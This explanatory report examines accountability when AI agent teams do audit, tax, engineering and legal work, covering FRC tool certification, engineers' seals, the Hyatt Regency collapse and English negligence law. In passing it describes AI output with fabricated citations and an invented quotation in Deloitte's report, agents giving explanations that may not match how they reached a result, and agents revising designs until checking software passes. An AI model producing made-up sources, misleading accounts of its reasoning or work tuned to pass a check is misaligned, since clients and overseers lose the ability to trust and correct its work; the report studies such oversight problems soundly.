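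In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* reported that commenters had asked the US audit board, in dozens of letters, to make AI and private equity's growing stake in accounting firms its top priorities. The board's new leaders had by then dropped everything on the 2025 agenda except the technology project, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026). The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), whose standards apply to audits of private companies, is considering guidance on generative and agentic AI, according to Accounting Today's *AICPA Auditing Standards Board plans future projects*.

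Standard-setters have some reason to wait before writing detailed rules for AI agents. Existing standards require evidence, supervision and reliable tools, and detailed rules written for the agents of 2026 could soon be out of date. But without such rules, each firm decides for itself how much testing is enough.

### The FRC's procedure for approving a tool

The FRC's guidance of March 2026 gives British firms much more detail, although it sets no pass mark. It is addressed to the central teams that build tools, and it presents its measures as options for the firm's professional judgment. Applied to the five-agent lease team, the procedure would look like this:

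1. **Define the use.** The firm certifies a tool for a stated use, not for audits in general. "Extract the rent and term from English retail leases, including amendments" is a use that it can test. A broader definition means fewer certifications, but each needs more work.
2. **Design the workflow.** People keep the tasks that AI does badly. The workflow should allow the system to return to an earlier step when it meets something unexpected, because a fixed sequence would carry on even if the writer noticed a reference to a missing amendment.
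3. **Certify the tool.** The firm examines the information going into the system, the way the parts fit together and the results. Tests should include normal cases, unusual ones, a wide variety of documents, and cases aimed at known weaknesses such as overconfidence.
4. **Train the staff.** Auditors need to know when not to use the tool and what errors it made in testing. The firm may also require them to use prompts that specialists have written and tested.
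5. **Set the control points.** These should reflect the main risks that testing revealed. A person at a control point can make things worse if she doesn't understand the task or simply trusts the machine.
6. **Review the output.** The reviewer needs enough knowledge of the subject to recognise an error, which for some tools means a specialist.
7. **Monitor and recertify.** The firm watches for patterns of failure. It may certify the tool again after a material change to a component, a new use, a change in auditing standards or simply the passage of time.

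Firms usually can't examine a model's training data, because its vendor won't share it. The FRC says this may affect how much testing the firm does, but doesn't treat it as a reason to avoid the model. It also says that a firm may do its own tests even if an outside body has vouched for the tool. A firm could therefore still test a tool that has a certificate like the one KPMG obtained.

Some firms release a tool to a few teams before fully certifying it. These teams often carry out the full normal procedure alongside the tool, as KPMG's staff did in Project Exponential.

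### Why a less accurate tool can improve an audit

The firm also has to decide how many errors it can accept. The FRC says that a higher risk of faulty output may be acceptable if the audit as a whole becomes more likely to detect a material misstatement.

Suppose 20 of the 400 leases contain an unusual obligation that belongs in the accounts. An auditor who reads a random sample of 40 leases and recognises 95 per cent of these obligations will find about two. A tool that recognises only 80 per cent but reads all 400 leases will find 16, about eight times as many.

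The comparison leaves out what the auditor can infer from a sample. If she finds two problematic obligations in a sample of 40 leases, she can estimate that there are about 20 in the full 400, so she knows she has to do more work. If a tool reads all 400 leases and lists 16, the list looks complete. She can estimate that it missed about four only if the firm has measured how often the tool misses such obligations on similar leases.

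The FRC notes that an AI procedure may cover every item but be less conclusive about each one than a traditional test, and that there may be no way to compare the two numerically. It also warns that a firm's audit method can break the standards even when the tool works as intended, if the method treats the tool's output as stronger evidence than it is.

Its example of a tool that picks out risky revenue contracts shows how a firm might set the level. The firm first decides how much assurance it wants from the procedure. From that and the tests its auditors will perform on the selected contracts, it works out how good the selection has to be. It then compares the tool with other ways of choosing a risk-based sample and sets the score at which a contract is selected. Lowering that score gives the auditors more contracts to test, which takes more time but leaves fewer risky contracts unexamined.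 Auditors also have to watch for signs that the tool has sorted a client's contracts badly.

### Lighter review and unchanged accountability

Two statements in the FRC's publications seem to conflict. The guidance says that a less extensive review may be appropriate if a tool consistently does well in testing and staff know how to use it, but the FRC announcement says that accountability for audit quality hasn't changed. A partner might reasonably object that she is being asked to check less while remaining just as accountable.

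In principle, an audit partner can be accountable for work without redoing it. Partners have long relied on sampling software and audit methods that someone else in the firm approved. Under the guidance attached to ISA 220, a team may ordinarily depend on the firm's policies and procedures, unless its own experience or other information suggests that they won't work for the audit in question.

That exception matters here because a partner can't decide whether a certified tool suits her client without knowing what the firm tested it on. If the tests used only clean, single-document leases, they don't cover a folder with loose scans, and she should either have people read those leases or ask the central team to test more. If all she has is the message "approved for lease audits", she can't notice the problem. She still owes the duty but can't fulfil it, which is the second kind of accountability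 gap.

In both of the FRC's worked examples, the audit file records that the team used the tool and how the results affected the audit, while the firm keeps most of the technical documentation centrally. This is efficient, since 500 audit teams don't each need a copy of the same test results. But the partner needs at least a summary. It could be a single page listing the kinds of document the firm tested the tool on, how often it failed on each, the model version and any remaining problems. The FRC expects training to cover known weaknesses, and its revenue example gives teams criteria for when they may use the tool, so the page would only put that information in front of the partner when she signs.

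Firms may not have had all of this information to give. In June 2025 the FRC published a review of how the six largest UK firms certified automated tools, and found that they did not formally measure how the tools affected audit quality. The review predates most of the agent systems now in use, and firms may have improved since.

American rules separate the firm's approval of a tool more sharply from the partner's evidence. PCAOB staff say that AS 1105 applies to evidence for the audit opinion, not to the information a firm uses to run its quality system. The firm decides how reliable that information has to be, based on the risk. A tool may therefore pass the firm's approval process on evidence too weak to support an opinion, so the partner still has to ask whether its output is good enough for the particular client's accounts.

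If a certified tool fails on the kind of document the firm certified it for, investigators should first question the people who tested and approved it. Regulators can do this under ISQM 1 and QC 1000, which make the firm's leaders responsible for its system of quality control. If the partner used the tool for something it wasn't certified for, or ignored a warning, investigators should question her. Both of the FRC's statements can hold if investigators make this distinction. But because only the partner's name is on the report, she could easily be blamed for the testers' mistakes and become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

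### Agents compared with other auditors and specialists

Auditing already has rules for relying on work the partner didn't see being done. Two kinds of outside contributor are most comparable to an agent team.

A component auditor examines part of a group, such as a foreign subsidiary. ISA 600 requires the group's auditor to consider whether the component auditor is competent, has enough time and meets the independence rules. The group's auditor must then direct and supervise the work, decide how much of it to review, and take responsibility for the opinion on the whole group. Much of this suits AI agents well, particularly the rule that component auditors must report certain matters they notice, such as suspected fraud, even if these lie outside the assigned tests. An agent that extracts data into a table with four columns has nowhere to record that a signature looks forged, so a firm could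 usefully add a fifth column for anything unusual.

AS 1206 lets the main auditor divide responsibility for an audit with another firm. She states in her report how much of the company the other firm audited, and that firm issues its own report on its part. This works because the other firm has a licence, is independent of the client and can be inspected, sued or struck off. A vendor's AI agents don't meet these conditions, so a partner can't state in her opinion that they audited the leases and leave responsibility for that part to them.

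A specialist, such as a property valuer or an actuary, has expertise in a field other than accounting or auditing. ISA 620 requires the auditor to evaluate the specialist's competence and objectivity, and then the assumptions, methods and source data behind the findings. She doesn't need to be able to do the valuation herself. This is closer to her position with a language model, whose workings she can't follow either. Checking the source data would then mean checking the folder of leases.

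A specialist does work that the auditor isn't trained to do, while agents mostly do ordinary audit work. A partner who relies on a geologist's estimate of an oil field has a good reason for not checking every calculation. That reason doesn't apply to a lease, which she can read herself. Her reason for not reading all 400 leases is cost, and the standards on specialists don't address that.

| | Component auditor | Specialist | Agent team |
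|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for trusting its competence | Licence, experience and inspections | Qualifications and reputation | The firm's own tests |
| Can explain its work | Yes, and can be held to the answer | Yes, and can be held to the answer | It can generate an explanation, which may not match how it reached the result |
| Likely pattern of errors | Varies between firms | Varies between people | May repeat across clients that share a tool |
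| Can take over part of the partner's responsibility | Yes, under AS 1206 | No | No |

The pattern of errors matters most for a large group. If ten firms audit ten subsidiaries, one firm's bad habit affects one subsidiary, but if all ten firms use the same extractor, a weakness in reading amendments could affect the whole group. Comparing the subsidiaries, which might otherwise expose the weakness, would then show nothing unusual.

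### Independence when the tool finds something useful

An auditor must also be independent of the company she audits, and agents can put this at risk by finding information that would help the company. For example, a team of agents that reads every lease may notice that the retailer is paying for a shop it could have left last year. The auditor would like to tell the retailer, which would welcome the information.

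The FRC published guidance on this problem in November 2026, after auditors asked for help applying its ethical standard. The regulator accepts that such findings can benefit companies, but warns that sharing them can sometimes threaten an auditor's integrity, objectivity or independence (Umesh, 2026, *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*). The risk is greater when the work behind a finding was not part of the audit. Reporting an overpayment found during a test of rents is therefore safer than instructing the agents to search all 400 leases for savings. The search takes almost no extra work once the leases are loaded, which makes it tempting, but it is close to management consulting.

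The guidance also covers auditors who let a company use the technology to produce its own findings. Suppose the retailer uses its auditor's lease tool to calculate the liability in its accounts, and the auditor then checks it with the same tool. The figures will agree even if the tool missed a lease amendment. The auditor would be reviewing her own firm's work, and the test would have almost no value as evidence.

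### What inspectors could look for

A regulator can act against bad audit work by agents under the existing standards on documentation, evidence and supervision. It could do so, for example, if a file doesn't identify the leases that an agent inspected, or if the partner didn't question a table with obvious gaps. The FRC says that its March guidance "is not a response to identified quality deficiencies" and describes it as a codification of good practice.

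Inspectors may have trouble spotting the serious errors. They usually select some audits and read parts of the files, so they start with the same documents as the partner. To find lease 212, an inspector would have to compare the file with the retailer's own records or ask to see the tests behind the tool.

The PCAOB intends to base its inspections more on firms' quality systems, which could help. If an inspector finds that a firm never tested its extractor on amended leases, every audit that used the extractor may have a problem. Under the September amendments, a firm that discovers a deficiency in one audit must look for similar ones in other audits only if the deficiency caused, or could cause, insufficient evidence or a wrong overall conclusion. A fault in a shared tool that reads major contracts would often meet that test.

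### Consulting reports and tax returns

The best-known AI failure at a large accounting firm was in a report, not an audit. In 2025 Deloitte charged the Australian government about A$440,000 for a report on a system that automatically penalised people who didn't meet the conditions of their welfare payments. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee and issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a generative AI tool.

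The department said the report's findings and recommendations still stood, but Rudge thought nobody could trust recommendations that rested on such a method. The corrected references don't settle the disagreement, because a reader can correct a false footnote without knowing whether the argument depended on it. Because the work was consulting, ISA 220 did not apply and there was no audit opinion to withdraw. The remedy was a partial refund, which need not reflect the harm a wrong recommendation might do.

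Since December 2024, the international code of ethics for accountants has required them to decide whether a technology's output is appropriate for its intended purpose before they use it. Relevant factors include whether anyone has tested the technology for that purpose and whether the accountant or an available expert understands it well enough to explain it. The code covers consulting and tax work as well as audits.

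Tax returns are more like the signed work in the rest of the profession. In the United States, the signing preparer is the person primarily responsible for the overall accuracy of a return. If the return understates the tax because of an unreasonable position that she knew or should have known about, she can face a penalty of $1,000 or half her fee, whichever is greater, and more if she was reckless. Since 2024, the AICPA's tax standards have included a section on relying on tools, which leaves the accountant responsible for judging whether a tool is suitable.

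American law does not count someone who provides only typing or other "mechanical assistance" as a tax return preparer. In 1985 the Internal Revenue Service took the view that a computerised service could go beyond mechanical assistance and make its provider a preparer as well. An agent team that decides whether a payment is deductible does much more than typing, so its vendor might also be a preparer. The person who signs the return would still be one.

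Unlike an auditor, a tax accountant may rely in good faith on what her client tells her without verifying it, under Circular 230, the Treasury's rules for tax practitioners. But she can't ignore the implications of information the client has supplied, and she has to ask questions if it looks wrong, inconsistent or incomplete. If a retailer sends both a lease and an amendment that changes the rent, and an agent picks one figure without mentioning the other, she never sees the inconsistency she should have asked about. The rule covers information "furnished to" the practitioner as well as information she actually knows, so she could be at fault for failing to ask about a document that only an agent had opened. She therefore needs a system that reports conflicts between documents to her before resolving them.

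## Engineers' responsible charge and seal

Many American states require an engineer to have directed the work on a drawing while others were producing it before she can seal it, so carefully checking the finished drawing is often not enough. A lawyer, by contrast, can meet her duty to the court by carefully checking a brief that somebody else has finished.

The seal is a stamp or digital image that identifies the engineer and her licence. Each state writes its own law on when she may use it, but many borrow from the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are 69 licensing boards. The council's *Model Law* (2023) is a template for state statutes, and its *Model Rules* (2022) are a template for the boards' regulations. The usual test for responsible charge is direct control and personal supervision. Because that test is brief, some states explain it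 in more detail.

### Control before and during the work

The Nebraska Administrative Code's *Direct Supervision of Work* specifies what control involves. The engineer must personally know the project's scope, needs, limitations and special requirements. She must also have the authority to change, reject or approve both the work in progress and the final product, and must exercise that authority through a "continuous process of examination, evaluation, communication, and direction".

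North Carolina's board, NCBELS (2024), removed the word "employee" when it rewrote its rule in 2024, so the duty no longer depends on who employs the people doing the work. The engineer needs full professional knowledge of the work and control over it. According to ethics training from the state's transport department, NCDOT (2026), she must also be able to answer questions about it and keep records, and she has the burden of proving that she was in charge. New Jersey likewise requires records that establish "regular and effective supervision" (*N.J. Admin. Code § 13:40-9.1*).

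The Washington Administrative Code's *Providing direct supervision* requires the engineer to keep control of the decisions behind the findings, analyses and details, and to personally direct and oversee the work. California's test is easier to meet after the work is done, because *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 16 § 404.1* lets the engineer either make the engineering decisions or review and approve them. But the engineer must still review the decisions themselves, and a finished drawing doesn't list them. If an agent chose a bolted joint over a welded one, the drawing shows the bolts but not the alternative or the reason for rejecting it.

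These rules would require an engineer overseeing a team of agents to act at three stages. Before the work starts, she would set the loads, the building code and the assumptions. During the work, she would see important choices while she could still change them. Before sealing the design, she would check it and make sure she could explain it. The middle stage is the hardest because the rules suit designs that take weeks, when a supervisor can check a junior's work every few days. If the agents finish a design in an hour, "continuous" direction could mean watching them for the whole hour or stopping them at a few control points. None of these rules specifies how many control points would be enough.

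### Sealing work that someone else produced

A Missouri case tested how far an engineer can go in adopting another person's work. A builder in Independence disputed a $17,000 fee with its architect and hired an engineer, Bruce Bird, to complete the architect's unsealed plans. Bird added structural and storm-water calculations, revised the roof structure, moved a doorway and sealed every page. Nobody claimed that his plans were substandard, but the licensing board suspended him for three years because he had not supervised the architect.

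The Supreme Court of Missouri, in *Bird v. Missouri Board of Architects* (2008), reversed the decision. It held that the law on seals allocated personal responsibility and did not require an engineer to supervise another licence holder, such as an architect. The duty of "immediate personal supervision" applied to work by people without a licence, such as draftsmen.

An agent has no licence, so on this reasoning it belongs with the draftsmen. An engineer could still argue that she had prepared the plans herself if she reworked an agent's draft as thoroughly as Bird reworked the architect's, but the argument would be weak if she only read the draft. Missouri has also tightened the statute. *Personal seal, how used, effect of* (Missouri Revised Statutes, 2019), in the version in force since August 2014, requires an engineer to prepare every document she seals or personally supervise its preparation.

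A Missouri rule on sprinklers and fire alarms offers a more practical model for agents. The rule, published by the Missouri Secretary of State, lets an engineer seal documents that set the design and performance criteria. A certified technician may then do the layout and sizing, and the engineer reviews and approves the resulting drawings. Missouri accepts this as immediate personal supervision, although the engineer need not be present for the layout. The arrangement relies on the technician's certificate, which shows that an outside body has examined the technician's ability to do this kind of work. A firm that wanted to use an agent instead would need results from testing it on similar buildings, and the rule as written would still require a technician.

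### The ethics decision on AI

The Board of Ethical Review of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) publishes advisory opinions on described situations, and licensing boards make their own decisions. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* (Case 24-02) concerns an environmental engineer who had relied on her mentor to review her drafts. After he retired, she used AI for two jobs for the same client.

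The first was a report on a groundwater contaminant. She gave the software the client's information, refined the draft with a few prompts, checked key facts against journal articles and searched for copied phrases. The second was a set of plans and specifications for changes to groundwater infrastructure. She used a drafting tool that was new to her and gave its output only a cursory review. The client found misaligned dimensions in the plans, and safety features required by local regulations were missing. She had not told the client that she used AI in either case.

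The board considered three questions:

- **Was it ethical to write the report with AI?** Partly. She was competent and had checked the text thoroughly, but she had put the client's private information into an open tool without permission and had left out technical citations.
- **Was it ethical to produce the design with AI?** Using the tool was not unethical in itself. Failing to maintain responsible charge over the tool and its output before sealing the documents was.
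- **Did she have to tell the client?** Not unless the contract required it, although the board favoured openness where AI plays a substantial role.

The opinion is inconsistent on the third question. According to its discussion, the AI's contribution is large enough to warrant disclosure under the society's rule on giving credit, but its conclusion is that there is no professional or ethical obligation to disclose it.

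The second answer matters most for agent teams. NSPE's definition of responsible charge requires an engineer to be actively involved from conception to completion, and expressly rules out reviewing documents after they are prepared without having been involved in the design. The board compared the software to an engineering intern. An engineer should give the software guidelines and constraints, challenge its recommendations, and understand the result before accepting it.

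Yet the board accepted that the report was under the engineer's direction and control, largely because she had checked it carefully afterwards. The two answers may be consistent because she had monitored the site for over a year and used the AI mainly for prose, whereas the drafting tool was making engineering choices. The opinion doesn't settle whether an equally careful check would have been enough for the plans. Under NSPE's definition, it would not have been, unless her instructions and adjustments counted as involvement in the design.

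The board also drew on two of its older cases. In one, from 1990, it accepted that engineers could seal documents produced with computer-aided drafting and design, including those prepared by others under their direction. In the other, an engineer bought a CD-ROM whose advertisement promised that someone who had never designed a highway could click on "Highways" and begin. He then started offering design services in a field he didn't know, which the board found unethical. Agent teams make it more tempting to offer services in an unfamiliar field, because their output may look entirely professional.

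### What licensing bodies have written about AI

The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors advised in 2024 that AI software is a tool and that the state's engineering law and rules do not directly ban it. In 2025, the member boards of NCEES adopted a position statement on AI (NCEES, 2025). The full text, in the NCEES policy manual (2025), leaves ultimate responsibility with the licensed professional and forbids her to use AI to practise outside her competence. She must independently check the results before anyone implements them, and the methods, data sources and assumptions behind them should be clearly documented.

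The statement encourages state boards to write more specific rules, but it does not mention agents or how they should hand work to one another. "Independent checks" is therefore open to interpretation. A firm could argue that a critic agent provides them, even if it runs on the same model and receives the same inputs as the design agent. The statement's wording counts against that argument because it gives licensed professionals the duty to check.

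None of the 96 motions in NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) mentions AI or would change the definition of responsible charge. One would define the seal as showing that the professional is "in responsible control of the sealed document". If states adopted that phrase, an engineer who first saw a drawing after the agents had finished it might claim to control the document despite never having controlled the work that produced it.

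The same motions reproduce a requirement from the Model Rules that a digital signature be under the sole control of the person using it and become invalid if any data in the document changes. An engineer therefore can't give an agent her signing credentials. An invalid signature will also reveal that a drawing was changed after she signed it, but the signature won't reveal a change that an agent made just before she signed.

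### The Hyatt Regency walkways

The best-known example of a late design change that nobody properly checked is the walkway collapse at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City. On 17 July 1981, two walkways fell into the crowded lobby, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. The facts here come from the Missouri Court of Appeals decision in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988).

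The fourth-floor walkway hung directly above the second-floor walkway. In the original design, six long steel rods ran from the atrium roof through both walkways. Each walkway rested on its own connections to the rods, so the upper one did not hold up the lower one. The steel fabricator, Havens, had trouble making this arrangement and proposed two sets of shorter rods, one to hang the upper walkway from the roof and the other to hang the lower walkway from the upper one.

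When two people hang from the same rope, one above the other, each needs a grip strong enough for one person. If the lower person lets go of the rope and holds the upper person's ankles instead, the rope still carries two people, but the upper person's grip now has to support both.

The two walkways together weighed 142,000 pounds. If all six positions shared the weight equally, each walkway put 142,000 ÷ 12, or about 11,800 pounds, on each of its connections. The figures below exclude the weight of people on the walkways.

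| Load at each of the six positions | One long rod | Two shorter rods |
|---|---|---|
| Rod above the fourth floor | 23,700 lb | 23,700 lb |
| Fourth-floor connection | 11,800 lb | 23,700 lb |
| Second-floor connection | 11,800 lb | 11,800 lb |

The change doubled the load on the fourth-floor connections, which failed. It did not change the load on the upper rods or the roof, so someone who checked only those would have found nothing wrong. Federal investigators found that even the original design of the connection had only 60 per cent of the capacity required by the city's building code, and the one actually built had 31 per cent.

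G.C.E., the structural engineering firm, had several chances to find the problem. Its project engineer, Daniel Duncan, intended the fabricator, Havens, to design the connections. His preliminary sketches included information on loads, but the final drawings left some of it out and showed the connections as if he had already designed them. Havens reasonably took them as finished, so each firm thought the other had designed the connections.

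When Havens proposed the second set of rods, Duncan approved the change without the necessary calculations and told an architect that it was sound. Havens then sent its shop drawings back for review. A technician at G.C.E. checked the sizes and materials, noticed the change from one rod to two, and asked Duncan about it. Duncan replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". The firm's own procedures called for a detailed check of such connections, but Duncan didn't review the fourth-floor connection.

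The last chance came when part of the atrium roof collapsed during construction. The owner paid G.C.E. to recheck the whole atrium, and Jack Gillum, the firm's president, promised that "he would personally look at every connection in the hotel". The firm checked only the roof steel but reported that the walkways were satisfactory.

### What the court decided about delegation

Gillum had put his seal on the structural drawings. Missouri's licensing board revoked the certificates of Gillum, Duncan and the firm, and the appeal court upheld all three revocations. The court reversed one finding against Gillum, about the atrium review, because the board had not included it in the charges.

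Gillum argued that he couldn't accept responsibility for drawings made by the fabricator's employees because he had no authority to direct them. His argument resembles Matthias's claim that responsibility requires control. The court rejected Gillum's argument. Under Missouri law at the time, an engineer who sealed any of the plans took responsibility for the whole engineering project unless he expressly disclaimed part of it, and Gillum had disclaimed nothing. The court called this duty "non-delegable" and held that Gillum was also responsible for Duncan's failures. It reasoned that an engineer accepts this responsibility in exchange for the right to practise, and that clients pay him for it.

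The engineers also pointed out that their profession customarily let fabricators design connections. The court replied that a custom can't override a statute. An engineer could have someone else design a connection, but she would still be responsible for whether it was adequate.

Two other parts of the decision are relevant to agents. First, the board did not have to prove that a particular mistake caused the collapse. The engineers could be disciplined once their defective design went into the building with their approval, even if nothing had collapsed. Second, missing records counted against them. Duncan testified that he had calculated whether the steel could resist a certain force, but the calculation was not in the firm's files, where it would normally be. The court thought it reasonable to infer that he had not done the necessary work.

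### When one agent changes a design and another checks it

Suppose an engineer uses a team of agents to design similar walkways. The first agent produces the one-rod design. A second agent, preparing drawings for the fabricator, replaces each long rod with two short ones because they are easier to make. A critic agent checks the sizes and steel grades against the original design, as the technician did, and finds that they match. If it also flags the extra rods, the orchestrator might dismiss the warning because the total load hasn't changed. The engineer receives a complete set of drawings and a report with no open issues.

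Under the reasoning in *Duncan*, she couldn't defend herself by blaming the second agent or by showing that other firms trust their critics. Her seal would cover the connection whichever agent designed it. If she saw the drawings only at the end, she would probably also fail the tests in Nebraska and Washington, because she took no part in deciding to change the rods.

She could have prevented the error with a handoff rule requiring any change to how a load reaches the ground to come back to her with a new calculation for every part it affects. Ordinary code could block the release of a drawing if a connection had changed more recently than its calculation. The critic should also work out the loads from the new drawing instead of comparing it with the old one, because a comparison can confirm that every rod is the right size but miss that one connection now carries two walkways.

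The analogy is limited because Duncan and Gillum lost their licences for gross negligence, which the court treated as "conscious indifference to a professional duty". They had ignored a direct question and vouched for checks that nobody had made. An engineer who tested her agents, set sensible control points and still missed an unusual error would remain responsible for the drawing, but the case doesn't show that she should lose her licence.

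Missouri's statute was unusually clear that sealing one document could make an engineer responsible for the whole project, and other states may divide responsibility differently. *Duncan* was a disciplinary case, so it doesn't settle who would have to compensate the victims.

Agents would also change which failure is most likely. At the Hyatt, a person noticed the change and asked the right question, and a more senior person dismissed it. An agent team may raise hundreds of questions about a large building, most of them trivial. An engineer who spends ten seconds on each could dismiss the important one without being as careless as Duncan.

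### Duties under England's Building Safety Act

The UK has no general licence or seal for engineers. Anyone can use the title "engineer", although only people registered with the Engineering Council can call themselves chartered engineers. England instead assigns duties to people according to their role in a building project. Parliament passed the Building Safety Act in 2022, after the fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people, and new duties for designers took effect in October 2023.

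A designer must be competent and must take all reasonable steps to ensure that a building built to the design would comply with the building regulations. When several firms are involved, the client appoints a principal designer to plan, manage, monitor and coordinate the design work. This duty fits agent teams fairly well because it covers how the parts of a design fit together as well as the parts themselves. The duties don't mention AI agents, but they fall on people and organisations, so a firm that used agents to produce a design would itself be the designer.

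The rules are stricter for "higher-risk" buildings, mainly blocks of flats at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. The Building Safety Regulator must approve the design before construction starts. The project team must then record changes to the approved design and explain why the building will still comply. It must notify the regulator of more serious changes and get its approval before starting the most serious ones.

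This kind of change control addresses what went wrong in Kansas City more directly than a seal does, because somebody has to justify each change when it is made. An agent could fill in the record automatically, so the record would protect people only if a competent person read and checked the explanation. The stricter regime would not cover a hotel like the Hyatt, because hotels don't count as higher-risk buildings.

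### Plan checking by public authorities

An official who doesn't work for the designer also checks most building designs. In the United States, a city or county usually examines the plans before it issues a building permit. This check can be effective, as in *Bird*, where the city's planning commission rejected the architect's first plans and listed the changes it wanted. In the NSPE case, the client noticed that safety features required by local regulations were missing, but an official could have noticed if the client hadn't.

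Plan checkers are less likely to find an error like the one at the Hyatt. They compare the plans with written codes and seldom have time to recalculate every joint. They also review the plans submitted with the permit application, while fabricators usually prepare their shop drawings later. Checkers who had studied the one-rod design in detail might have found that the connections were too weak, but they couldn't have caught the later change to the design. A permit doesn't excuse the engineer if the checker misses an error, since building codes commonly provide that a permit does not authorise a violation.

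Automation could make this check less independent. If applicants can run the authority's plan-checking software in advance, as they can in Los Angeles, their agents may keep revising a design until it passes. The authority then learns very little by running the same software again. The software can't detect any violations that remain, so only the official's own examination can catch them.

For the most complex bridges and other road structures, the UK's highway authorities require a check by a separate organisation. A second engineering firm doing its own calculations from the drawings would have a good chance of finding an overloaded connection, whether a person or an agent had drawn it. The owner would pay for part of the engineering twice, which is easier to justify for a suspension bridge than for a garage.

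## Who bears the loss: negligence, contracts and insurance

A licensing board can take away an engineer's licence, but a client who has lost money because of her work normally has to sue to get any of it back. The client must prove that somebody was negligent and then find a defendant or an insurer who can pay.

Suppose the agents that reviewed the retailer's 400 leases missed a break clause. The rent on the retailer's largest shop is £400,000 a year, and the lease has ten years to run. A clause on page 61 lets the retailer leave after five years if it gives six months' notice. The extractor reports "no break", and the professional signs a memo that repeats this. The retailer wants to close the shop but believes it can't. It discovers the clause a month after the deadline for notice, and owes another five years' rent, or £2 million, on a shop that nobody wants to sublet.

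Very few cases about liability for AI have reached the courts (Whittaker, *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*). The fullest guide to how English judges might decide one comes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and academics chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales. Six barristers drafted its legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, 2026), and the taskforce published the final version on 7 July 2026 (Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). The statement doesn't bind judges. Its main conclusion is that existing English law can deal with most harms from AI. The final version kept most of the draft and added analysis of duties that can't be delegated, losses with several causes, and claimants who are partly at fault (Mishcon de Reya, *AI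 and liability*, 2026).

### The duty of care and delegation to software

The firm plainly owes the retailer a duty. In England, a firm that sells a service must carry it out with reasonable care and skill, and the client can usually sue for breach of contract, negligence or both. American law puts much the same duty on lawyers and accountants, although the elements of negligence vary by state, as Lawfare explains. Using AI changes this duty little. In one of the taskforce's examples, which A&O Shearman's *AI liability* summarises, a radiologist owes her patient a duty whether or not she uses AI to read a scan.

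A professional can't escape this duty by delegating the work. In *Moresk Cleaners v Hicks* (1966), an architect let a building contractor design the structure of a laundry extension, and the design was defective. The court held the architect liable because the client had hired him to produce the design and had not agreed to let him delegate it. A firm that blames its AI agents has a weaker excuse than the architect did, because a client could have sued the contractor but can't sue an AI agent.

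But agents change who can be at fault. If a trainee carelessly misses the clause on page 61, the firm is vicariously liable for her negligence, however well the partner supervised her. The taskforce concludes that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because only a legal person can commit the original wrong. If an extractor misses the same clause, the retailer has to find a person who was careless, such as the partner who approved the tool or the professional who checked its work. A firm that replaces trainees with agents could therefore become harder to sue.

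A court could avoid that result by asking whether the service as a whole met the standard, because the firm promised careful work, not just careful staff. It could also treat the firm's duty as "non-delegable". The taskforce says a hospital trust could be liable under such a duty for a fault in a diagnostic tool, even if it had taken all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. But the taskforce's examples concern hospitals and employers, who protect people from injury, and a judge might not extend such duties to advice about leases.

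### What reasonable care requires

Under England's *Bolam* test, from a 1957 medical case, a professional is not negligent if a responsible body of her peers would have done the same. The test still applies to clinicians who use AI, according to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026).

Agent teams are so new that her peers may not have settled on any practice. The taskforce expects courts to look at professional guidance, expert evidence, and how the firm chose and tested its model. It thinks a firm is likely to be in breach if it fails to investigate a new system before using it or to oversee its output. Failing to tell the client where it used AI may also be a breach. Corporate Compliance Insights warns that claimants in the United States may also cite a firm's own AI policies and public statements as evidence of the standard. The retailer could,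 for example, quote a promise on the firm's website that a lawyer reads every lease.

American judges sometimes express reasonable care as a formula, which Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A person should take a precaution if its cost, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose the firm's tests show that the extractor misses a valuable break clause in one lease in 1,000, and that paying a person to read a lease costs £200. For the retailer's largest shop, *P* × *L* is 0.001 × £2 million, or £2,000, so somebody should have read that lease. For a small shop where a missed clause would cost £50,000, *P* × *L* is only £50, so relying on the extractor is reasonable. Courts rarely have such figures, and English judges weigh the same factors without a formula. But a firm that tests its agents properly will have such figures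 on file, and the retailer's lawyers can ask for them.

If most firms check only twenty leases in 400, that helps the defendant but doesn't guarantee she will win. English courts can reject a common practice that makes no sense. In *Edward Wong Finance v Johnson Stokes & Master* (1984), solicitors in Hong Kong routinely handed over the money for a property in return for the other side's promise to send the documents later. One solicitor ran off with the money. The Privy Council held that the lender's solicitors had been negligent, because the risk was foreseeable and they could easily have avoided it.

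American courts often let a profession's customs set the standard for its own members, but they are stricter with other businesses. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm. Neither had a working radio, which would have brought a weather warning, but few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Hand held the owners responsible anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

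That reasoning also supports the taskforce's most discussed suggestion, that a professional could be negligent for *not* using AI. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* lists the statement's three examples:

- A radiologist does without an affordable system that is extremely good at finding tumours.
- An auditor does without a system for detecting fraud among so many similar transactions that people could not review them individually.
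- A solicitor does not advise a client to consider an AI-assisted tool for reviewing a large volume of documents.

According to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*, the test for such negligence is whether a reasonable professional of comparable rank or specialism should have used AI in that context. A&O Shearman's lawyers would normally leave the choice of tool to the professional and expect liability mainly where the choice could make a major difference. Hughes-Williams and Brain (2026), in *Legal statement on liability for AI harms*, add that firms differ widely in resources and AI adoption, which makes a common standard hard to predict.

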